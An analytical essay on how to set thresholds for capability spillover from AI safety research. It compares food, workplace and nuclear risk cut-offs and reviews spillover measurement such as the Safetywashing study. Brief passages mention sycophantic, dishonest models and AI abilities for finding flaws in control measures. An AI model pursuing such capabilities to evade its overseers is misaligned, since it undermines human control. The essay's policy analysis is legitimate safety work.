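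The FDA complied seven years later. Its *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"* (2002) deleted the definition and required a negative result from the approved test. The agency expected the change to cost companies very little, apart from possibly a longer wait between an animal's last dose and slaughter, and it received no comments. The eCFR's *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987), current as of August 2026, still works this way. A one-in-a-million risk sets the minimum sensitivity of the test, and the test's detection limit determines whether the meat passes.

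This arrangement partly fixes the main weakness of a zero rule, which is that it gets stricter as instruments improve. The limit stays the same until officials approve another test. But companies supply the tests, and a company that submits a more sensitive test than the FDA requires makes its own limit stricter. A rule on capability spillover that specified a benchmark and a number of questions would also stay fixed, and laboratories would have the same reason not to offer a more sensitive test.

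### The trouble with measuring a stand-in

Carbadox, an antibiotic that farmers mix into pig feed, shows how the calculation works and how it can fail. The drug and some of the substances it breaks down into cause cancer. The FDA's order *Phibro Animal Health Corp.; Carbadox in Medicated Swine Feed* (2023) describes the steps the agency took in 1998.

It began with the most potent of the carcinogens and estimated that a lifetime risk of one in a million corresponded to 0.061 parts per billion in a person's whole diet. Pork is only part of that diet, so the limits for each tissue could be higher, at 0.305 parts per billion in muscle, 0.915 in liver, and 1.830 in kidney and fat. Residues lasted longest in the liver, so that was the tissue to test.

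The approved test measured QCA, a breakdown product that the FDA does not consider carcinogenic, rather than the carcinogens themselves. The agency believed that the dangerous residues disappeared within 72 hours while QCA lasted longer, so the carcinogens would be gone well before QCA in the liver fell below 30 parts per billion. On this basis, it cut the required wait before slaughter from 70 days to 42.

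Later studies made the FDA doubt this. Nobody had established how the amount of QCA related to the amount of carcinogenic residue, so a low QCA reading did not show that the meat was safe. In November 2023 the FDA revoked its approval of the test and proposed withdrawing its approval of the drug. The manufacturer, Phibro, sued, and a federal court dismissed the case as premature, according to FDA Law Blog's *From the Porcine to the Ridiculous to the Court of Appeals*. Two years after the order, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) complained that carbadox was still on the market with no approved way to check for it.

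Benchmarks have the same weakness as QCA. A coding score is a stand-in for general capabilities, so a flat score is reassuring only if someone has shown that the two change together. The carbadox case also suggests writing down in advance what happens if the test turns out to be invalid. The law allowed the drug only with a valid test, but farmers could keep using it during the long withdrawal proceedings.

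### Trivial risks and significant ones

Most American laws are less rigid than the Delaney Clause, and courts have let agencies ignore small effects under them. The case usually cited is *Alabama Power v. Costle*, a 1979 case about air pollution permits. The federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency can normally make exceptions "when the burdens of regulation yield a gain of trivial or no value". The next year the EPA used this power to set how much pollution a factory could add without a full review, such as 40 tons of sulphur dioxide a year.

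Congress can rule out *de minimis* exceptions, as the court later found it had for carcinogenic colours. An agency also can't use the *de minimis* power to avoid a rule that does some real good merely because it thinks the costs are higher. That would be a cost-benefit judgement, which requires separate authority from Congress. People discussing capability spillover could easily confuse the two. A *de minimis* exception could cover a project because it adds almost nothing to capabilities, but not because its safety benefit outweighs a fair amount of added capability.

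In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a new limit on benzene in workplace air because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had not first shown that workers faced a "significant risk" under the existing limit of 10 parts per million. OSHA had cut the limit to 1 part per million because benzene causes leukaemia and the agency's policy was to reduce exposure to any carcinogen as far as industry could manage. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for four of the justices that a workplace can be safe without being free of risk.

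Stevens declined to say exactly where significance began, but he gave two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act. These risks differ by a factor of a million, so OSHA had wide discretion over where to draw the line. The agency eventually estimated the risks and in 1987 adopted the limit of 1 part per million again.

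*If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?*, a paper on combined exposures, credits the benzene decision with a large part in making American agencies estimate risks before regulating them. Previously, OSHA had needed to show only that benzene caused cancer and that industry could reduce exposure. But the decision did not require OSHA to call any remaining risk trivial. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, observe that OSHA calls the risks it leaves in place acceptable and has not claimed that they are insignificant. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a research agency with no power to regulate, took a stricter position in 1976, when it first called for no detectable exposure to proven carcinogens.

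Under the benzene decision, the regulator has to show that a risk is large enough to regulate, whereas under the food additive law, the company has to show that its product is safe. A threshold for safety research could put the burden of proof on either side. The choice matters because spillover is hard to measure, so whoever has the burden will often lose.

The appeals court in Washington decided the vinyl chloride case in July 1987, three months before *Public Citizen*. Vinyl chloride is a carcinogenic gas used to make plastic. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to limit such pollutants with "an ample margin of safety", but scientists could not identify any level without risk. Environmentalists therefore argued that the only lawful limit was zero. The EPA had instead set the limit at the lowest level that the best affordable technology could achieve.

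Judge Robert Bork, writing for the full court, rejected both positions. He held that "safe" did not mean free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without considering either unsafe. The EPA first had to decide what level of risk was acceptable, based only on health. It could then consider cost and feasibility when deciding how much further to reduce the risk. In 1989 the EPA decided that a risk of about one in 10,000 for the most exposed person was generally acceptable, and aimed to get as many people as possible below one in a million.

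Judges on the same court thus read two laws about carcinogens in opposite ways within a few months. Congress had used a flexible word in one and a flat prohibition in the other. Anyone drafting a spillover rule would do well to state whether it exempts small amounts, rather than leave that to later interpreters.

### A cut-off for untested substances

Chemicals from packaging migrate into food in tiny amounts, and under the 1958 law even these can count as food additives. Rulis (1992), an FDA official, pointed out in *Threshold of Regulation* that the law had no cut-off, so the agency could spend a lot of effort on substances for very little gain in public health.

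The FDA had been considering a cut-off for decades. *Fathoming Food Packaging Regulation Revisited* describes a 1969 draft that would have exempted most substances entering food at no more than 50 parts per billion. The exemption did not cover known carcinogens or some other especially toxic substances. The FDA never adopted the draft, but packaging companies came to rely on it.

In 1995 the FDA set a threshold of 0.5 parts per billion of a person's diet, or about 1.5 micrograms a day. The threshold is for substances that nobody has tested thoroughly. A substance known or suspected to cause cancer cannot qualify, because the Delaney Clause still applies to it. Rulis (1987), in *De Minimis and the Threshold of Regulation*, had suggested deriving such a number from toxicity and cancer tests on a large sample of other chemicals. FDA scientists looked at the potency of hundreds of known carcinogens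 and concluded that, even if an exempted substance later turned out to cause cancer, the lifetime risk at that level would probably be below one in a million.

This may be the most useful idea in this history for AI research, since most safety projects will never get a thorough test for spillover either. If researchers measured the spillover of a few hundred past projects, a funder could use the spread of results to decide which kinds of new project have too little spillover to need testing. The sample must resemble later projects, though, and a new safety method may work through a mechanism that no earlier project used.

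The FDA's limit applies to each use of a substance, so it does not cap the total amount of exempted substances in a person's diet. The limit is still in effect, but it matters less because Congress created a quicker notification system for packaging materials in 1997, and companies now use that system for most new materials.

### Britain's three zones

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, uses two risk cut-offs. It published this approach in 1988, after the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station asked it to say what level of risk was tolerable. In 2001 it extended the approach to other industries.

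A risk above the upper line is unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances. For workers, the line is a one-in-1,000 chance of death per year, which was roughly the risk in the most dangerous ordinary jobs. For the public, it is one in 10,000, which was about the average person's chance of dying in a road accident at the time. HSE set a stricter limit for the public because they had not chosen the risk and got less from it.

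Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats a risk of death below one in a million per year as broadly acceptable and does not usually ask for more to be done. Between that level and the upper limit, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. The operator must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it was worth, a test that English judges laid down in a 1949 case about a coal mine. Most of the regulatory work concerns risks in this middle range, where the numerical limits alone don't determine whether a risk is tolerable.

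In 2001, HSE added a separate limit for disasters. The chance of an accident killing 50 or more people at any one site should be less than one in 5,000 a year. This limit covers many deaths at once, but it doesn't add up small risks from different sites. The scheme is still in use, probably in part because it leaves so much to case-by-case judgement and regulators have to defend numbers only for the extremes.

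### Below regulatory concern

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear materials in the United States, tried something more ambitious and failed. In 1985 Congress told it to work out when waste was too weakly radioactive to need special disposal. In 1990 the NRC published a policy called "below regulatory concern", which covered waste, old nuclear sites and consumer products.

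The policy would have let the NRC exempt a practice that gave no individual more than 10 millirem of radiation a year. Americans received about 300 millirem a year from natural sources. The limit was 1 millirem for widely distributed products, because one person might be exposed to several of them. The policy also limited each practice's collective dose, the sum of the doses to everyone exposed, to 1,000 person-rem a year.

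The NRC assumed that risk is proportional to dose, with about five fatal cancers for every 10,000 person-rem. A practice at the collective limit would therefore cause about half a death a year. The NRC accounted for accumulation more than the FDA or HSE had, but it did not limit how many practices it could exempt, so the total risk could still grow.

Many people heard that the government would allow radioactive waste in ordinary rubbish tips and radioactive scrap in household goods. States objected that they would lose the power to require stricter disposal. The NRC suspended the policy in 1991 and tried but failed to negotiate a consensus with its critics. In the Energy Policy Act of 1992, Congress cancelled the 1990 policy and a 1986 policy on waste, and confirmed that states could regulate waste the NRC exempted.

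The number was also less modest than the name suggested. Over a 70-year life the cut-offs compare roughly like this:

| Cut-off | As stated | Risk over 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, residues of animal drugs | 1 in 1 million per lifetime | 1 in 1 million |
| Britain, broadly acceptable | 1 in 1 million per year | 1 in 14,000 |
| EPA, most exposed person | 1 in 10,000 per lifetime | 1 in 10,000 |
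| NRC, 10 millirem | 5 in 1 million per year | 1 in 2,900 |
| Britain, limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 140 |

Some of these figures cover only cancer and others cover any death, but that difference can't explain such wide gaps. "One in a million" is 70 times stricter at the FDA than at HSE because the FDA applies it to a lifetime and HSE to a single year. A spillover limit would also need a stated period, since half a day's acceleration per project is very different from half a day per year.

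### What had to be in place first

All of these regulators could measure a dose, or thought they could, in units such as parts per billion or millirem that mean the same thing in different laboratories. When the FDA lost confidence in its measurement of carbadox, the one-in-a-million standard was still in its rules, but nobody could tell whether pork met it. Researchers do not yet have a comparable unit for capability spillover.

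Regulators also had a model for estimating deaths from the dose. These models were often shaky, as the gap between Mantel and Bryan's curve and a straight line shows, but people could argue about a particular curve and choose a cautious one. The equivalent for spillover would be an estimate of how much more likely a catastrophe becomes when capabilities arrive a week earlier. Nobody has a counterpart to animal tests for making that estimate, and people who work on AI disagree about whether some kinds of spillover are even harmful.

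The NRC's proposal failed because states and much of the public did not accept that the commission should make the decision for them, even though it had good measurements and a workable model. Scientists had studied radiation and its effects on people for decades, and could measure radiation far below the proposed limits. HSE produced its numbers after a public inquiry asked for them, and they have lasted since 1988.

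## Choosing the kind of rule: zero, a fixed cap, a ratio or net benefit

Suppose researchers could measure both effects of a safety project perfectly. Call the safety gain *s* and the capability spillover *c*, each in points on an agreed test. Somebody would still have to decide which combinations to allow. There are four main options:

- Under a zero rule, a project passes only if c = 0.
- Under a cap, it passes if c is no higher than a fixed limit, whatever s is.
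- Under a ratio rule, it passes if s/c is above a minimum. A project with some safety gain and no spillover passes automatically.
- Under a net-benefit rule, it passes if the value of s is greater than the cost of c.

The Delaney Clause was a zero rule, and the FDA's one-in-a-million standard was a cap. Britain has a net-benefit rule weighted towards safety, which requires adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

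Three invented projects show how the rules differ. The first is a filter against an old jailbreak, a trick for getting a model to ignore its restrictions. The filter gains 2 safety points with no capability spillover, but nobody uses that jailbreak any more. The second is a monitor that watches AI agents for dangerous actions, and the third is a form of honesty training. The fixed cap allows at most 2 points of spillover, and the ratio rule requires at least 4 safety points for each point of spillover. For the net-benefit rule, a panel values each safety point at 1, except the filter's, which it values at 0. The panel scores the harm from c points of spillover as c², because it thinks large jumps in capability do disproportionate harm.

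| Project | s | c | Zero | Cap | Ratio | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old jailbreak filter | 2 | 0 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail (0 against 0) |
| Agent monitor | 3 | 1 | Fail | Pass | Fail (3) | Pass (3 against 1) |
| Honesty training | 30 | 5 | Fail | Fail | Pass (6) | Pass (30 against 25) |

No two rules give the same answers for all three projects, but the ratio and net-benefit rules are more similar than they look. If every safety point were worth *v* and every capability point did *w* of harm, a project with *s* safety points and *c* capability points would pass the net-benefit test when *vs* > *wc*. This is equivalent to *s*/*c* > *w*/*v*, which is a ratio rule. The two rules differ only when some safety points matter more than others, or when harm is not proportional to spillover.

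### Keeping spillover close to zero

Hendrycks and Mazeika mainly want a better balance between safety and capabilities, but they also think near-zero spillover is practical. They accept no need for safety researchers to advance capabilities themselves, even if some safety problems require more capable models, because plenty of important and neglected problems don't, and researchers can wait to study the models that others are already working to build. They also reject the argument that a well-meaning team should race ahead of its competitors, because they doubt it could keep its lead and think the money might reduce risk more if it went to safety research.

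Some supporters of minimal spillover accept that the balance is what ultimately matters, but don't want researchers to decide by estimating it. Philosophers distinguish between a criterion of rightness, which determines which choice is best, and a decision procedure, which people follow when they choose. Somebody who always underestimates traffic may catch more trains by leaving an hour early every time than by working out the best departure time. Researchers have similar trouble with ratios because the estimates are uncertain, companies pay well for capability gains, and people who want to do a project tend to find reasons it would help safety. Aiming for as little spillover as possible leaves less room for wishful thinking.

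This is a good argument for a cautious default, though wishful thinking can also affect what people count as spillover. A team could call an improvement "reliability" and leave it out of c.

The same supporters would see more reason to accept some capability gains if safety progress ever became impossible without them. They also warn against oversensitivity, since even talking about catastrophic risk could attract attention and investment to AI, and that is a poor reason to keep quiet. Their position is therefore a strong presumption against capability gains, with exceptions, not a zero rule. But deciding when safety progress has become impossible by other means takes much the same judgement they wanted to avoid.

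A strict zero rule tends to steer people towards irrelevant work, because many fixes for problems in real systems also make those systems more useful. An agent that stops deleting its users' files, for example, is both safer and more useful. The old jailbreak filter passes easily because it doesn't change what anyone does. A ban can also push people towards a worse substitute, as with food dyes.

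### A fixed cap

A fixed cap allows small capability gains without requiring anyone to estimate the safety benefit. This is an advantage because the benefit may be preventing a failure that no current model is capable of. Researchers also know the limit before they start.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a formal version in which a fund would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with general capabilities is at or below a limit. The correlation, ρ, runs from 0 to 1 and is measured against the main statistical factor behind models' scores on many benchmarks. The fund sets its limit somewhat below the model's critical value of ρ to leave a margin. The critical value rises when research produces more safety for each unit of spillover and falls when safety is further behind.

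So the fund would weigh benefits and costs once, for all its work, and then give each project a simple test. That seems a sensible way to choose a cap, but the fund would also need to limit how much capability a project can add. A correlation measures how closely a project's effects follow general capabilities, not how large they are, so a large project with a low correlation could add more capability than a small one with a high correlation.

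A cap ignores benefit. In the table, the useless filter passes but honesty training fails, and it would still fail if it gained 300 safety points instead of 30. A per-project cap also encourages teams to split up their work. Three papers with less than 2 points of spillover each would pass, even if their combined spillover equaled that of honesty training.

### A ratio of safety to capability

A ratio rule takes benefit into account. If the same amount of work could produce either 1 point of safety with no spillover or 10 points of safety with 1 point of spillover, many people would prefer the second option, which a zero rule would forbid.

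The usual relationship between safety and capability sets a lower bound for the ratio. If 10 points of capability normally bring 5 points of safety, a project makes differential progress only if it adds more than 0.5 points of safety per point of capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't say how far above the usual trend a project should be.

Ratios are also awkward to calculate. Doubling the scale on which safety is scored doubles the ratio, so a minimum of 4 is meaningful only for specified tests. When spillover is small, a small measurement error can also change the ratio greatly. A project that gains 2 points of safety has a ratio of 20 if its spillover is 0.1 and 10 if it is 0.2, and few benchmarks are precise enough to distinguish those two spillovers.

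A more serious objection is that a ratio sets no limit on total spillover as the work scales up. Ten projects like the honesty training would gain 300 safety points and 50 capability points, which is still a ratio of 6. If the panel applied its squared harm measure to the total capability gain, the harm would be 2,500 against a benefit of 300.

Some safety work also has to happen in sequence because each step depends on the one before. Suppose a problem needs ten years of consecutive work and dangerous systems are eleven years away. Research that brought those systems two years closer would leave too little time, however much progress it made on other problems. A single project is very unlikely to speed things up that much, but a whole field might.

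### Net benefit

The simplest net-benefit rule is to approve a project if s − Xc is positive, where X is the amount of safety that would make up for one unit of spillover. In principle this is the right test, if s and c include everything that matters. It is also the only one of the four rules that the old jailbreak filter fails. But reasonable people can disagree about both s and c for the same project.

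*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* gives an example, a dispute over whether to make models better at the philosophical and conceptual reasoning that alignment research needs. The main essay argues against this because models are bad at messy questions and unreliable when nobody can check the answer, and it holds that these weaknesses hinder ordinary AI research as well as alignment research. It adds that today's reasoning models came from asking models to think step by step, which once looked like a harmless way to get better answers.

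A commenter who works on such projects replies that one of the few remaining speakers of Ainu, a language of northern Japan, could make a model much better at debating ethics in Ainu without making it much better at debating ethics in general, and that philosophy might be similar. The commenter also complains that the essay doesn't weigh benefits against drawbacks, even though most alignment work and the alternatives to it have some unwanted side effects.

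The two sides disagree about how far a skill learned in one area carries over to others, and experiments could help settle this. Until then, the result of a net-benefit test depends on who judges it, because a panel that expected a lot of carry-over might reject a project that a panel expecting little would approve.

The commenter raises another problem for all four rules. Safety researchers may add little to the general abilities that companies are already pursuing, but much more to abilities that companies are not trying to build and that would help an AI system take over, such as finding flaws in the measures meant to control it. A rule that counts only general capabilities would leave out this effect, but a net-benefit judge could include it without redefining c.

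### If useful safety work needs capability work

Some people think useful safety research cannot avoid advancing capabilities, partly because AI systems now do some of the research. One commenter who holds this view finds Claude Opus 5.5 much more helpful for experimental alignment work than Opus 4.1, and expects ordinary capability work to make models better at conceptual alignment research too. If they are right, a near-zero rule would exclude some of the most productive projects.

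The essay answers that a model's ability may not be the main obstacle. People can hand alignment research to a model only if they trust it, and current models can be sycophantic and dishonest. *Against racing to AGI* replies more broadly to people who want faster progress for the sake of safety. It argues that fierce competition gives companies a reason to put their staff and AI systems to work on capabilities and on fending off rivals, which leaves less labour for safety.

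A funder could reasonably accept work on safety methods that make a model more capable as a side effect, but turn down most projects that deliberately build a stronger model so that researchers can study its dangers sooner. Refusing to work on some safety methods because of their side effects means never having them. Projects that build stronger models advance capabilities much more, and less is lost by waiting, because the easy discoveries will still be there when somebody else builds a model of that strength.

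### The case for stopping safety research

A few writers go further and argue that some or all safety research does more harm than good. *AI Safety* (2024) makes the argument with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher and falls from a dangerous height instead of from 4 feet. If an AI system is going to keep growing more powerful until it fails, a safety measure that postpones the failure will also make it worse.

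The climber doesn't have to be certain to fall with the chalk for the argument to work. Let p be the chance that chalk gets her safely to the top, and suppose she would certainly fall early without it. If the early fall does damage D₀ and the late one D₁, giving her chalk is worthwhile only when:

(1 − p) × D₁ < D₀

If the late fall is 20 times as bad, p has to be above 95%. For a catastrophe that killed everyone, p would have to be even higher.

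But the comparison assumes that an early fall ends the climb. AI companies usually repair a product that fails and carry on, so an early failure may not prevent a later one. Some safety measures also limit the damage when something goes wrong, which makes them more like a rope than like chalk.

Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that superintelligent systems would be dangerous even under human control, because they would make catastrophic weapons easier to build. He worries that alignment work brings such systems closer by making AI easier to sell. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to succeed with the public, and ChatGPT's success helped start a race among companies. Paul Christiano, who developed the technique, has defended that work.

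Nielsen also thinks the safety gain is fragile. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training could make an openly available model far more helpful to someone making a pandemic agent. Nielsen says he doesn't know what a full solution would be, but he still sees some value in keeping AI under control. He suggests that people ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens governance and defences elsewhere, and he nearly always prefers work that does the second.

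*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* covers only work inside companies such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. It argues that safety methods cannot keep up with the complexity other engineers are adding, that tools for inspecting and aligning models help turn them into products, and that research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. The Scientific American opinion piece *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* calls for a halt to AI development itself. Pausing safety research as well would lose much less if development had already stopped.

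*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* makes a different argument about P(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe. It argues that without regulation, cautious companies adopt new safeguards and slow down, while reckless ones ignore the safeguards and take the lead. The essay lists several ways this could be wrong, for example if businesses prefer to buy from safer companies. It also notes that the leading companies have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety, so the effect has probably not been large so far. It mainly recommends spending more on policy work, ideally without cutting research budgets.

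That argument supports allowing some spillover, since even a reckless company would want a safeguard that made its model more capable. A zero rule would exclude the methods such companies are most likely to use voluntarily.

Other critics of alignment research don't want to stop it. *Position* (2026), which warns that alignment methods could help censors, still opposes a halt because chatbots without proper safeguards have already been linked to suicides, and because mistakes will matter more as systems act with less supervision. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) says it is an open empirical question whether alignment work makes misuse more likely. It suggests looking for ways to prevent an AI takeover without giving people fine control over what AI systems do, since bad actors could exploit that control. It also calls for alignment papers to include a short assessment of how others might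 misuse the method.

The main objection to stopping safety research is that companies would continue capability research. Safety researchers do most of the work on safety but only part of the work on capabilities, so if they stopped, most safety progress would end while much of the capability progress continued. Safety research looks worse if we also count the help that people worried about AI risk gave in founding AI companies, but stopping now would not undo that.

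A commenter on *When is AI safety research harmful* disputes the idea that researchers should continue when in doubt because programmes are easier to stop than to start. The commenter argues that once people earn a living from some kind of research, it can be very hard to end, especially if outsiders cannot judge its value. Funders therefore have good reason to agree on a threshold before a programme begins.

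### Which rule suits which decision-maker

Minimal spillover suits individual researchers who are choosing between similarly promising projects, because they are poor judges of their own work and lose little by picking another topic. It suits them less well once they have found something important, because dropping it could mean losing a large safety benefit. At that point somebody else should weigh the benefits.

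A funder can compare many proposals on the same tests, so a ratio is useful for ranking them. But a ratio doesn't limit total spillover, so the funder should combine it with a cap. A project that has a good ratio but exceeds the cap, like the honesty training, could go to a closer review instead of failing automatically.

Laboratories have the best information for judging net benefit, but also the strongest financial incentive to misjudge it. They could still use the rule if people outside the project and its commercial side made the judgement, and the team wrote down its estimates of s and c before seeing the results.

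Governments are better off with a fixed cap, because inspectors and courts can check a measured limit without deciding how valuable the research is. The law should specify who can grant exceptions and on what grounds. The Delaney Clause had no such procedure, so Congress itself had to act to keep saccharin on the market.

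## Testing whether a safety method also raises general capabilities

A cap, a ratio and a net-benefit rule all need a figure for spillover, and even a zero rule needs some way to find it. A sensible experiment has four steps:

1. Before running anything, the team writes down which capabilities the method might improve, and why.
2. It trains one model with the method and a matched baseline without it, then tests both for safety and for capabilities.
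3. It works out how much of the safety gain the capability gain would normally have brought anyway.
4. It reports how large an effect the test could have missed.

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended the main measurements in 2022 and wrote a questionnaire that helps with the first step. They said much less about the last step, which matters a lot for setting a threshold.

### Writing down the expected effects

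The questionnaire is called an x-risk sheet, "x-risk" being short for existential risk. It has 15 questions, and six of them concern the balance between safety and capabilities. Researchers explain in words how the work helps safety more than capabilities, and how it might nevertheless speed capabilities up. They then tick a box if any of these is true:

- The work advances tasks that capabilities researchers already study.
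- It helps with general goals such as planning, efficiency or data compression.
- General cognitive ability or education strongly predicts how well people do at the skill.
- The safety gain comes along with, or as a result of, other advances in AI.

Hendrycks and Mazeika caution that no single answer is decisive. They filled in sample sheets for five existing papers. In the sheet on adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to fool it, they note that the method lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and raises training costs. They also mention that other researchers had used it to improve language models' overall performance.

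Another sample sheet covers Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games with labels for immoral actions. The researchers sped up text generation with the language model GPT-2 in a popular software library so that their experiments would finish in a reasonable time. The sheet lists this as a minor contribution to capabilities, since other tools gave similar speedups. Benchmark scores for the finished agents would not have revealed this contribution.

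Other researchers have since published their own sheets, some much more candid than others. *Representation Engineering*, which introduced a technique for reading and steering a model's internal activity, says the work does not broadly improve general capabilities because the underlying model stays fixed. The danger it names is that people might worry less about deceptive AI and race harder to develop AI.

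In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) studied how an AI system that learns from human feedback should choose among teachers with different expertise. Their experiments used simulated teachers and two simple control tasks, so the direct effect on capabilities was small. But they worried that further progress in modeling human preferences, which had already improved language generation, could hasten existential risk and let people with less expertise train advanced systems. They expected the work to do more good than harm but were not sure.

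*HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for automated attempts to make models misbehave, notes in its sheet that such tools could make AI more reliable and so give companies more reason to deploy it autonomously. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) warns in its sheet that a model can pass every consistency check and still be unsafe.

The tick boxes are hard to compare across papers. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (Hou and Green, 2023) discusses how to align AI with the values of individuals, organisations, nations and the world. Hou and Green trained no model, but they ticked the box for papers that improve safety alongside other advances, perhaps because the question also mentions "the study of AI". The representation engineering paper left that box empty, so a funder who counted ticks could easily decide that the philosophical framework was the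 riskier project.

None of these answers includes a measured capability gain. A sheet is more useful as a prediction that the team can use to decide what to test. Daniels-Koch and Freedman's answers, for example, suggest checking helpfulness and sequential decision-making if somebody applies their method to a large model.

Hendrycks has made similar predictions for whole research areas. Work on anomaly detection mostly tries to get better warnings from a fixed model, so it should do little to raise general capabilities. Automated attacks on text models don't seem to improve general capabilities much, but training examples that people write to trick a model do seem to. Lie detection could uncover knowledge that a model normally hides, which developers might then use to get more advanced behaviour. These are reasonable starting guesses, but they date from 2022 and a team should still test them.

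### Choosing a fair baseline

The baseline should differ from the treated model only in the safety method. OpenAI did this in its safe-completion experiment by giving two copies of one model different safety training. If the method needs 10% more computing power, the baseline should get 10% more ordinary training. Otherwise, the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of a larger computing budget.

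Training also involves chance, so two runs of the same recipe can produce models with slightly different abilities. Testing each model on more questions will not remove that difference. The team therefore needs several runs of each version, which is expensive for large models.

Refusals can hide a capability gain. If safety training makes a model reason better but also makes it refuse 3% of harmless biology questions, its biology score might not change. Counting refusals separately from wrong answers would show both effects.

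Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest using any measure that tracks general capabilities, such as rewards in Atari games or accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Testing a language model requires a wider range of measures, including tests of the abilities the team listed at the start.

### Moving along the trend or away from it

Hendrycks and Mazeika use anomaly detection as an example of differential progress. They base the example on a plot that compares image classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet with their skill at detecting anomalies. The plot measures detection skill by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random anomalous image a higher anomaly score than a random ordinary one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

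Even if the trend continued to perfect ImageNet accuracy, AUROC would reach only about 88%, so the detector would still rank about one pair in eight in the wrong order. To do better, researchers need methods that move a classifier above the trend line.

The calculation for a single method is short. Let Δs be the change in the safety score, Δc the change in the capability score, and b the slope of the trend:

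differential progress = Δs − b × Δc

The slope is an estimate, so the differential progress is uncertain too. Suppose a method adds 6 points of AUROC and 5 points of accuracy, and each point of accuracy normally comes with between 0.2 and 0.8 points of AUROC. The differential progress could then be between 2 and 5 points. The trend also describes classifiers in general, and particular techniques can depart from it. Hendrycks gives the example of mixup, a common training technique that blends pairs of images. It improves general capabilities but makes anomaly detection worse.

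### The Safetywashing study

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), named for the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress, looked for the same kind of trend in language-model safety. The models it tested, such as Llama-3 70B, are now far behind the best ones, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have built on the approach.

They began with 26 chat models and their scores on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had the same average and spread, then computed the first principal component. This is the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model:

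capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's rescaled score on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. The single number captured 70.8% of the variance in the scores, because a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. The number was 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B and −7.56 for the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B.

Next they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation. If no models tie, the formula is:

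ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Identical rankings give 1, or 100%, and opposite rankings give −1, or −100%. The result is the benchmark's capabilities correlation.

Ren and colleagues judged what counts as a high correlation by noting that scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The researchers called any correlation below 40% low.

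| Safety area | Benchmark | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Harmful behaviour in games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Supervising stronger models | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Older attacks on text models | ANLI | 81.5% |
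| Jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Biological weapons knowledge | WMDP | −87.5% |

Higher scores mean safer behaviour in every row, so more capable models tended to flatter users more and to know more about biological weapons. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely correlated with capabilities, but the area of research did not reliably predict which ones. For example, more capable models knew more about ethics but did not behave more ethically in games, and they were better at resisting older text attacks but not jailbreaks.

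The choice of metric mattered as much as the topic. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy. Another, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The difference comes from an extra term in the Brier score. If c is a model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence, then:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

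Only the first term of the Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, measures calibration. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. A model that is always 85% confident and right 95% of the time is less well calibrated, but it gets a better (lower) score of 0.01 + 0.0475, or about 0.06. A laboratory that reported only Brier scores could therefore pass off an accuracy gain as better calibration.

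### What later studies found

Ren and colleagues had found that the questions with clear answers in BBQ, a test of social bias, mostly track capabilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, likewise found that BBQ accuracy ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

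They also found that safety benchmarks on the same topic often rank models quite differently, so a gain on one test of bias may be weak evidence of a gain on another. In contrast, the rankings from reasoning tests matched those from knowledge tests about as well as they matched each other. This gives some support for combining capability benchmarks into one score, at least for ranking models.

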